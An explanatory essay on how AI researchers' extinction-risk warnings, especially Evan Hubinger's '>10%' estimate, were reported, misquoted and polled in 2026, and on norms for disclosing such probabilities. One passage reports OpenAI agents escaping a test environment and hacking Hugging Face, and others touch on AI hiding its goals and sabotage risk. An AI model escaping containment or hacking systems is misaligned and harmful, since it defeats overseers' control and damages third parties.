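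A researcher could measure both understatement and exaggeration by comparing what listeners guess after real talks with the credences the speakers gave in confidence. Until someone does, personal experience is a poor guide. Insiders can notice understatement because they know what their colleagues say in private, while outsiders are more likely to notice exaggeration because they mostly hear the loudest public warnings.

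## What happened when a safety researcher published his own number?

In September 2026 two AI researchers, Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, warned within hours of each other that AI could kill everyone. Only Hubinger gave a probability. Their posts reached far more people than most warnings about AI, so the coverage shows what can happen to a speaker's credence after he discloses it.

### What the researchers wrote

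On September 8, Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned after three years of training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his best-known sentence, which says AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers word their public statements "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Leahy and Alfour had made much the same complaint in 2023.

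Coxon's sentence is about other people's beliefs, and "could" doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. But "earnestly believe" is strong, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that AI's builders expect to die. Coxon mixed strong and weak words again in an interview the next day. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said serious leaders in the industry are on record as saying they "expect the potential for human extinction".

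Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

Two colleagues supported them without giving numbers. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems, wrote that developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Marks said he was speaking only for himself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

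Hubinger soon clarified his post. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* reports that he considered the risk from Anthropic's current models low. He feared superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and he thought this was coming faster than expected. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". In another statement, Anthropic supported a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace their releases together. Neither statement endorsed or disputed Hubinger's estimate.

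The clarification explained which systems Hubinger feared, but not how far above 10% his credence was. ">10%" could mean 11% or 60%, though readers probably assumed a figure close to 10%. In the posts that the press quoted, Hubinger also never said whether he thought humanity would probably survive.

Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with the 10% chance of a catastrophic loss of control that the typical researcher gave in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Hubinger's claim is much stronger, because the survey question also covered outcomes that people survive and had no deadline.

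### How the number travelled

Hubinger put his estimate directly after the warning, in a post of three sentences, so journalists didn't have to search for it as they did for the medians behind *AI 2027*, and many of them reported it. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives the number and attributes it correctly. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, also included the ten-year limit in the headline. A BBC report republished by Nairobi Law Monthly opens with "greater than 10%" and gives Hubinger's view of current models in the next sentence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that the figure was a personal estimate and that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event.

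*AI researchers 'earnestly believe' it could kill all humans* (Jones, 2026) gives Hubinger's number in the first sentence but not in the headline, so anyone who saw only the headline didn't learn how likely he thought extinction was.

The deadline changed too. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which leaves a little over four years at most, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs until September 2036. Axios quoted both men accurately but opened its story by saying three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) credits Axios, repeats the shorter deadline for all three, and leaves the probability out of its headline and summary.

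Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than" from Hubinger's estimate and added in the summary that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that wasn't in Hubinger's post. The condition changes the estimate even though the number stays the same. If there were an even chance of getting safeguards that removed the danger completely, a 10% risk without them would be only a 5% risk overall.

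The most basic error appears in *Gambling with our lives*, where CNN reporters Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman wrote that Hubinger believed the chance was "under 10%". This turned the minimum he had given into a maximum. Somebody probably misread his ">" sign, an easy mistake that would have been less likely if he had written "more than".

Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined the two posts. The headline attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon and attaches Coxon's deadline to it, although the article itself attributes both correctly. Suppose the risk were exactly 10% over ten years and equally high in each year. The risk by the end of 2030, about 4.3 years away, would then be

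$$1 - 0.9^{4.3/10} \approx 4.4\%$$

so the headline more than doubles it. The real risk is unlikely to be the same every year, and Hubinger might put more or less than this before 2030. But he didn't say so, and neither did Coxon.

Some of these errors, such as "under 10%" and "without proper safeguards", make the warning less frightening, while an earlier deadline makes it more so. Someone who read several of the stories could at least have noticed that they disagreed and checked the number against the post, which isn't possible when a warning gives no number.

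Many people must have seen Coxon's warning without seeing Hubinger's number. The BBC reported more than 10 million views for Hubinger's post, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported over 150 million for Coxon's. The comparison is rough because the counts are from different times, and many people saw Hubinger's figure in the news rather than in his post. Still, his disclosure couldn't correct the impression Coxon's post left on people who never saw the figure.

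### Alarm, threat or marketing

Many people were alarmed. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the singer Sheryl Crow asked her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, describes a message from a friend who reports on the arts and wanted to know what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". "Impending" suggests that the friend expected the catastrophe, though one text message, possibly half in jest, is weak evidence. Forlini herself gave Hubinger's figure correctly but then wrote that he had agreed AI "could very well" kill us all, which suggests a higher probability than his figure.

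Forlini mainly complained that Coxon's warning was vague. Coxon named no project to stop and no law to pass, and published no documents showing how managers had ignored a danger. Forlini quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that public anxiety would produce terrible policy. Coxon was mainly asking other researchers to consider calling for different conditions. But he also toured the media on the day of his post, so he should have expected a wider audience.

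Giving a probability does little to answer this criticism. Readers could see from Hubinger's number how worried he was, but the BBC noted that he didn't explain how AI might attack humanity. Readers who couldn't judge the reasoning had to decide how much to trust the person, so his motives, and Coxon's, mattered much more than they would have if either had published a detailed argument.

The computer scientist Cal Newport read the posts as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He argues that the researchers must mean a narrow kind of system, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next action and then carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. Newport thinks they become dangerous when developers give them hacking tools, remove the model's guardrails, set few limits on their actions and leave them to run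 unsupervised for days. In his view, the companies could stop developing these systems with almost no loss of revenue, so they are choosing to create the danger they describe.

Newport quotes Hubinger's estimate exactly, but then says the company's employees believe they are building a weapon they "likely can't prevent from accidentally deploying". "Likely" is much stronger than "more than 10%". Newport also says the employees declared no interest in stopping, but the posts he quotes contain no such declaration. Coxon had just left the industry, and Hubinger had said in 2023 that he would halt AGI progress if he could.

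In a second essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) denies that OpenAI or Anthropic can build superintelligence. He says nobody knows how to make such a machine or whether one is possible. If he is right, the companies can't carry out the threat, though he still expects powerful, poorly controlled agents to do serious damage.

Hubinger wrote a warning, not a threat, because he neither wanted the outcome nor demanded anything in return for preventing it. But Newport is right that the warning sounds different coming from someone who works for the developer. A ten percent chance that all 8.3 billion people die is 830 million expected deaths, and a company whose safety lead accepts that figure has to explain why it continues. The usual explanation is that if Anthropic stopped, a less careful company would build the technology first. Coxon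 attributed this argument to Anthropic's staff before rejecting it.

Other critics suspected marketing. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested to the BBC that some of the messaging might be "PR and marketing". Anthropic was preparing for a public share sale at a valuation of up to about $2 trillion, and saying that a product might overpower humanity can make it sound valuable. Critics also suspect that the leading companies want regulation that would burden smaller rivals.

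Coxon had denied in his original post that it was a marketing stunt, and his finances support that denial. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he left before any of his shares vested. He had worked there for four months, and shares begin vesting at six. Coxon still owns OpenAI equity, but he had publicly accused OpenAI of irresponsibility too.

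His sacrifice isn't evidence of Hubinger's sincerity, because Hubinger kept his job. Better evidence is that Hubinger had said he was willing to stop AGI progress three years earlier, long before the share sale. Telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future products would also be an odd way to attract them, and Hall himself reacted by pleading with them not to invest. Anthropic may still benefit from sincere warnings, but showing that it did wouldn't show that Hubinger's real credence was below 10%.

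### Why this warning spread

Earlier resignations had attracted much less attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with two of them by number of views:

| Researcher | Date | Employer | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
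| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic | More than 100 million within days |

Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's post may have started an availability cascade, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described in 1999. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can call it to mind. When one person mentions it, others find it slightly more plausible and mention it too, which makes it seem more plausible still. Some people may also join in because they don't want to seem indifferent. The belief can therefore grow without new evidence, whether or not it is true.

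A related process, the information cascade, can mislead people who reason well. Suppose people take turns saying whether a danger is real. At first the two possibilities are equally likely, and each person has a private clue that is right two times out of three. If the first two people both say the danger is real, the third should agree even if their own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after that, so the crowd's agreement reflects only the first two people's clues.

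If the danger isn't real, the first two people will both have misleading clues one time in nine, and both will have correct clues four times in nine. Otherwise they disagree, their clues cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. The crowd therefore ends up wrong with probability

$$\frac{1/9}{1/9 + 4/9} = \frac{1}{5}$$

no matter how many people join it. Someone who took a hundred million views as proof of Coxon's claim would be making this kind of mistake in a cruder form, since most viewers had no private evidence and many may not have agreed.

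The same caution applies to Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton. All four had worked at Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the intense culture of the leading companies distorts their employees' AI forecasts. But Hubinger's concern was on record years before Coxon's post, so the online excitement can't have caused it.

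Coxon's remark about private fears suggests another explanation. In a preference cascade, an idea that grew out of Kuran's earlier work, people who have been hiding an opinion start to voice it when they see that others share it. The quick support from Marks and Benton is consistent with this. If it happened widely, some of the apparent growth in worry came from people voicing worries they already had.

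Cascades can explain how a warning keeps spreading, but not why Coxon's spread widely when Sharma's did not. Lichtenberg points to anger at data centers. Polls showed opinion turning against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned, and by September 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disapproved of building them rapidly. Forlini gives more weight to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident gave people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a human did it.

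Publicity also mattered. Lambert notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and he suspects Coxon also asked AI safety groups to spread the word. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert considers this normal promotion rather than a conspiracy, since nobody involved seems to have foreseen the scale of the response.

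Hubinger's support also distinguished Coxon's post from the earlier ones, because a departing employee's accusation is harder to dismiss when a senior colleague confirms it. Hubinger's estimate may have helped, since a number makes a good headline, but it came with his job title, his agreement and his admission that Anthropic had no plan, so the view counts can't show how much each contributed.

Lambert thinks the episode was bad for the debate. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he worries about biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure made with AI's help. He fears people will now feel they have to choose between expecting doom and dismissing every danger. He still gives Hubinger credit for saying "kill all humans", because many people use the vaguer phrase "existential risk" to mean different things.

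### What the polls measured

The first large poll after the posts asked about the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on September 13–15. Seventeen percent said this outcome was "almost certain", another 20% saw a significant risk, and 26% saw a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

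The closest earlier poll is from The Argument, an online magazine. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Other polls from the first half of 2026 covered Americans' trust in information from AI (Quinnipiac University, 2026) and AI and jobs (CBS News, 2026, with YouGov).

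| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | March | Americans | Trust in AI's information | 76% trust it hardly ever or only some of the time |
| CBS News and YouGov | May 13–15 | 2,064 adults | Jobs | Most expect AI to reduce the number of jobs |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction | 27% consider it likely |
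| Politico and Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | AI destroying humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk |

The last two rows don't show a rise from 27% to 63%, because "likely" normally means more probable than not, while "moderate risk" has no such threshold. A person may call a 5% chance of everyone dying a significant risk because the outcome is so bad. The bar is even lower in polls about whether people are "concerned", since it is reasonable to be concerned about a 1% chance of extinction.

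If everyone in a country put the chance of extinction from AI at 12%, a poll might find that nearly all of them were concerned about it. A second poll, asking a different question, would find that almost nobody thought extinction was likely, and a third might find that everyone saw at least a moderate risk. The polls would appear to contradict one another, although every respondent held the same view.

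Politico's scale also mixes a probability ("almost certain") with descriptions of the size of a risk ("significant" and "moderate"). Someone who puts the chance at 60% has to choose "significant", and so might someone who puts it at 10%. Hubinger would presumably be among the 63%, along with people who are far more or far less worried than he is.

Landymore's article changes the meaning again by turning a moderate "risk" into a "moderate" chance. Its headline says that most Americans are terrified, but the poll did not measure terror. In June, many people who considered extinction likely weren't treating it as urgent. Among The Argument's respondents, 27% considered it likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents considered extinction likely without naming AI, so only about 2% did both.

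None of these polls shows that the warnings made people more pessimistic. Public First polled its sample only after the posts, so there is no earlier result for the same question. Two polls of this size, one before the posts and one after, could have detected a change of about three percentage points, but they wouldn't have isolated the effect of Coxon and Hubinger. Between their posts and the poll, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. The Argument's result also shows that, three months before Coxon resigned, many voters already thought extinction was likely.

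In Politico's poll, about half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% called the warnings marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. But a respondent could be sure that Hubinger meant what he wrote and still not know how likely he thought extinction was, whether 10%, 50% or 90%.

Nobody asked respondents which of those figures they would attribute to him. The 17% who considered the destruction of humanity almost certain put the risk far above the number he published, but they didn't necessarily misunderstand it. Some may have read his post correctly and disagreed, and others may never have heard of him.

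## Should advocates publish their probabilities, and in what form?

Less than a week after Hubinger's post, the engineer Jake Gold asked people at AI companies to stop attaching probabilities to extinction, though he didn't object to their warning about it (*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, 2026). Other critics agree that a probability nobody can check is worse than none, and some of their arguments are good.

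The first argument for disclosure is that listeners otherwise have to guess how likely the speaker thinks extinction is. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a sensible listener guessed 53% after a talk that opened with extinction, although the speaker's credence was 10%. If the speaker says "about 10%" and the listener believes it, the guess drops to 10% and no longer depends on the order of the talk. Words such as "it probably won't happen" help less, because they could mean 45% or 2%.

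Publishing probabilities also shows where people who sign the same text disagree. The Center for AI Safety could have asked everyone who signed its 2023 statement for their probability of extinction from AI by 2100 and printed the answers beside their names. Readers would then have seen that people with very different expectations shared a priority. Bruce Schneier, who overlooked the word "extinction" when he signed, would probably have noticed it if asked for its probability.

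Published probabilities normally let people check afterwards who was right, but this works badly for extinction. Suppose one researcher gives extinction a 10% chance over the next ten years and another gives it 1%. If humanity survives those ten years, the first researcher gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%. The evidence favors the second by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.90). People can hold these researchers to account only for predictions that can be checked sooner.

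### Are the numbers too unreliable?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic. Car insurers can use records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Past animal extinctions aren't evidence of whether a superintelligence would escape human control. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either, because the count would probably imply a tiny risk, but only from today's systems, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

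A good theory can make up for missing records. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic one will occur. AI has no comparable theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, even after months of trying to persuade one another.

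Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions gives little reason to trust their estimates of small risks, because exaggerating those risks barely affects overall scores. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, the exact forecaster would need about 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure of scoring better, and under another, about a trillion.

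This calculation lumps all the forecasts together. Someone who looked only at the events a forecaster had put at 1% could catch a gross exaggeration much sooner. If 300 unrelated events each really had a 1% chance, the probability that none of them would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a record of 300 such forecasts with no events would be reason to suspect exaggeration. The more serious difficulty is that even a perfect record on elections and wars would show little about extinction by AI.

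Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on these probabilities, since officials owe citizens a justification they can examine. They want forecasters to explain the evidence and method behind each forecast, but don't ask them to stop publishing.

Even if "10%" is a poor measurement of the risk, it can be an accurate report of what a researcher thinks, which is what disclosure is for. Leaving the number out doesn't improve the evidence. A researcher who tells legislators there is "a serious risk" is relying on the same hunch, and so are the legislators if they act on it. One reader of the essay also observed that if the risk is so hard to estimate, it is odd for Narayanan and Kapoor to be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it.

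Narayanan and Kapoor do point out that people react very differently to the same number, which disclosure can't fix. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label. Still, Khan's number made the difference obvious. If she had said only that she was optimistic, few people would have guessed that she put the chance of doom at 15%.

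### Expertise and evidence

Gold worries that most people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, will assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID-19 had such evidence from previous outbreaks, but people forecasting extinction don't. Gold also notes that Hubinger graduated from college only in 2019.

The engineer Bryan Cantrill makes a broader complaint in his essay *The contagion of fear*, which Willison (2026) quotes. Cantrill objects that Jacob Coxon mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how they would work, and that Coxon is an expert in neither. Cantrill argues that the public trusts technical experts because of what they know, so experts should be most careful when they raise an alarm.

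If Hubinger had left out the number and written only that AI could kill everyone, his job title would have given him just as much authority, and readers would have had to guess the probability. People in the French experiment took a doctor's "possibly" to mean 59%, even for insomnia. So a researcher who puts the probability at 10% may frighten the public more by following Gold's advice than by ignoring it.

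Gold is right that people can mistake a judgment for a measurement, but a speaker can prevent this by calling the number a judgment and avoiding precise figures like 12.5%. Cantrill asks for an explanation, which is harder to give and which a probability doesn't provide.

A single number also leaves out how much the speaker doesn't know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so the evidence makes you 1/6 confident that a star will come up, which Lohn calls Belief. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you assume stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

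Lohn suggests that experts divide their confidence about a catastrophe into three parts that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance. In Lohn's examples, the probability is then

$$p = \frac{C}{C + N}$$

An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 and one who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 both have a probability of 25%, but the first claims to have no ignorance about the question, while the second admits to knowing almost nothing about it.

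Few audiences would follow this in a talk, and anyone deciding how much to spend on a precaution still needs a single probability. The formula also assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part. If you expected half the hidden sides to have stars, the probability for the die would be 2.5/6, or 42%. But Lohn also proposes two plain questions that any journalist or legislator could ask after hearing a p(doom): how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

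### Copied and convenient numbers

Experts who publish their probabilities may copy one another. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that future forecasters will start from the medians of the 2022 tournament and adjust them only slightly. Forecasters have more reason to copy when organizers reward them for predicting each other's answers, as the 2022 organizers did because nobody can check a forecast for 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a high p(doom) seems to have become a sign of commitment to the cause within AI safety.

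Keeping the numbers private wouldn't stop colleagues from copying each other's estimates, since they would still hear them from each other, and outsiders would find the copying harder to notice. Collecting everyone's estimates before anyone sees the rest would help more, as would having speakers say whether they are giving an independent impression. Hinton's two figures are useful because they make that distinction.

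Another common objection is that speakers mean different things by "doom". They can fix most of this by naming the outcome and a date, but it is harder to state their assumptions about what people will do. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and governments can then decide whether to try. AI has no clear equivalent of doing nothing, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. "If nobody does anything" is therefore not specific enough, and speakers have to describe the policies they are assuming.

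Speakers can also pick a number for effect without lying. Suppose a researcher finds three views of AI equally convincing, and they imply extinction risks of 0.1%, 1% and 30%. The average is about 10% and the middle value is 1%, so the researcher could defend either. The average is the right figure for calculating expected deaths. But nearly all of it comes from one of the three views, and an audience that hears only "10%" won't know that.

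Advocates can describe the risk differently to different audiences even without giving numbers. The same researcher could call extinction "a real danger" in one speech and "a remote possibility" in another. Numbers make such shifts easier to catch, since a reporter can ask why someone told a Senate committee 10% and a podcast 1%.

### Experiments on wording

Some people leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in the UK, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw a single figure. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people, or a statement that the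 true number could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| What participants read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The sentence lowered both kinds of trust, while the range had no statistically significant effect on either. Across the first four experiments combined, a range slightly lowered trust in the number (*d* = −0.15), but a sentence lowered it much more (*d* = −0.55). The pattern held for migration, a subject on which the British public is divided. In the last experiment, on the BBC News website, some readers saw only that unemployment was 3.9%, while others also saw that it was "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made no detectable difference to readers' trust in the figure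 or in the statisticians.

These results suggest that "about 10%, with a range from 3% to 25%" will reduce trust in a speaker less than "about 10%, but this is very uncertain". One range in the experiments was even wider in proportion, from 17,000 to 215,000, and it didn't significantly lower trust when the article also gave the central figure. But the ranges all came from official statistics. If one person gave a range that wide for their own estimate of extinction risk, people might take it as an admission that the speaker has no idea.

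Readers of climate reports tend to misjudge probabilities expressed in words. The UN's climate panel uses a fixed vocabulary, in which "unlikely" means a probability below 33% and "very likely" means one above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study in which almost 11,000 people, in 25 samples and 17 languages, read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability that each expressed. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended.

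One group could look up the terms in the panel's conversion table, while the other saw the range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, the share who interpreted the phrases as the panel meant them was 27% in the first group and 40% in the second. Most people in the second group still got them wrong, but they did better with information that the first group also had. The journalists who misread *AI 2027* had the same trouble, because its medians were mostly in supplements. So a speaker who puts the probability of extinction at 10% should give that number in the same sentence as the warning.

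The wording of a probability also affects what people think about. In one experiment from *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, 802 people in the UK read a projection about whether warming would reach 3°C. "A 10–33% probability" and "a small probability" mostly made them think about how it might happen, while "unlikely" made them think about how it might not. They also believed more scientists agreed with the numerical version than with the "unlikely" one, although they were equally concerned about climate change in both cases. A speaker who says "10%" may therefore keep the audience thinking about extinction, and can balance this by also mentioning the 90% chance that it won't happen.

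These experiments tested how people judge official statistics or climate projections, which are based on data, not how they judge a person's credence in an event that has never happened. The nearest evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, whose organizers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very rare events. Respondents were giving probabilities, not interpreting someone else's, but a gap that large is a good reason to doubt that everyone interprets "10%" in the same way.

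### Four norms

Speakers could follow at least four rules. The table applies them to three people. For the talks, the audience is assumed to guess 53%, as in the earlier example.

| Norm | A speaker at 10% opens a talk with extinction | A speaker at 60% gives the same talk | An adviser at 15% briefs officials only on bioweapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always disclose | States 10% | States 60% | States 15% |
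| Disclose when asked | States 10% if someone asks | States 60% if someone asks | States 15% if someone asks |
| Disclose when the message would otherwise suggest a higher credence | States 10% | Need not give a number | Need not give a number |
| Give reasons without numbers | Explains how AI could kill everyone | Explains how AI could kill everyone | Explains the danger of bioweapons |

Requiring advocates to always disclose their probabilities is the simplest rule to enforce, but it would push people who have no stable credence to invent one, which is Gold's complaint. They should be free to say they have none, or to give a very wide range.

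Advocates should at least disclose their probabilities when asked. Doing so takes almost no effort, and refusing invites suspicion. But disclosure on request doesn't reach people who see only a headline or a post, and they make up nearly all of the audience for a warning that spreads as far as Coxon's did.

Giving reasons without probabilities is enough for readers who can check the argument themselves, but not for an audience that has to rely on the speaker's belief.

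The rule about messages that suggest a higher credence fits best with the earlier tests for misleading speech, since it applies when speakers can foresee that people will overestimate their credence. But speakers have to guess what their audience will infer, and some will guess whatever lets them avoid disclosing their credence. The rule also lets the adviser leave officials believing that the adviser hardly worries about extinction.

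The second weakness is easy to fix. Speakers should disclose their credence whenever a message would lead people to think it is much higher or lower than it is, and whenever someone asks them directly. The adviser would then have to mention the 15%. The speaker whose credence is 60% still wouldn't need to volunteer a number, because an audience that guesses 53% is already close.

### A specimen disclosure

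A researcher who wanted to be as clear as possible could publish something like this:

> I think there's about a 10% chance that AI causes the death of every human being by the end of 2050, assuming governments regulate AI about as lightly as they do now. If they made companies prove that each system was under control before training a more powerful one, I'd say 4%. I'd consider anything from 3% to 25% reasonable. The 10% is my own judgment of the arguments, not a measurement, and it drops to 6% when I give weight to well-informed people who disagree with me. Researchers are trying to build a test that reliably detects when an AI system is hiding its goals. If they succeed within three years, I'll lower my estimate to 5%, and if they don't, I'll raise it to 20%.

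The last three sentences make a prediction that people can check. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. If *q* is the probability that the researchers fail to build the test, then

$$20q + 5(1 - q) = 10$$

so *q* = 1/3. The researcher has implied a two-in-three chance that a working test will exist within three years. If several such predictions go wrong, listeners will have a reason to distrust the 10% long before 2050.

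All of this is too long to read out at the start of a talk, but a speaker could say, "I think there's about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050, so I expect us to survive." That takes a few seconds and includes the parts that journalists most often get wrong. The rest can go on a web page, as long as the speaker doesn't count on people reading it.

### When the warning comes from a company

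In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed that AI companies calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. He called it the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project who had considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

Compton's colleagues could work from the physics of nuclear reactions, much as astronomers can use orbital physics for asteroids. AI companies have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do, so their calculation would mostly combine their staff's opinions. It could still be worth publishing if it set out each step, as Joseph Carlsmith's report did with its six premises, because outsiders could then say which step they rejected.

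Companies can also describe the danger in words. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk of its models' own actions contributing to a later catastrophe. If people read risk reports as they read climate reports, many will take "very low" to mean a higher probability than the company intended.

Two days after Coxon's and Hubinger's posts, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would address the end of civilization in the documents for its share offering. The public filing came in late October. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*) and run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary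 risks*).

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The headline is more specific than the filing's wording, which is qualified by "could" and includes no probability. A month earlier, The Straits Times reported the same wording in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), alongside a photograph of Hubinger captioned with his estimate of more than 10%. Readers could easily have mistaken one employee's estimate for the company's.

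The filing is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's leaders think extinction is. Lawyers list risks that may be very unlikely, partly because shareholders can sue over one that the company left out. Investors know this, so they can read the list without assuming that each risk is likely. They also have little use for the probability of extinction when choosing between shares, since no investment would pay out afterwards. The general public has more reason to want the number, but a share prospectus is written for investors.

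A company doesn't have a single credence, because its employees disagree. It could instead survey its staff anonymously on the probability of human extinction from AI by a fixed date, and publish the full spread of answers by seniority. Samuel Marks has said that Anthropic's more senior employees are generally more concerned, and a survey would measure the difference.
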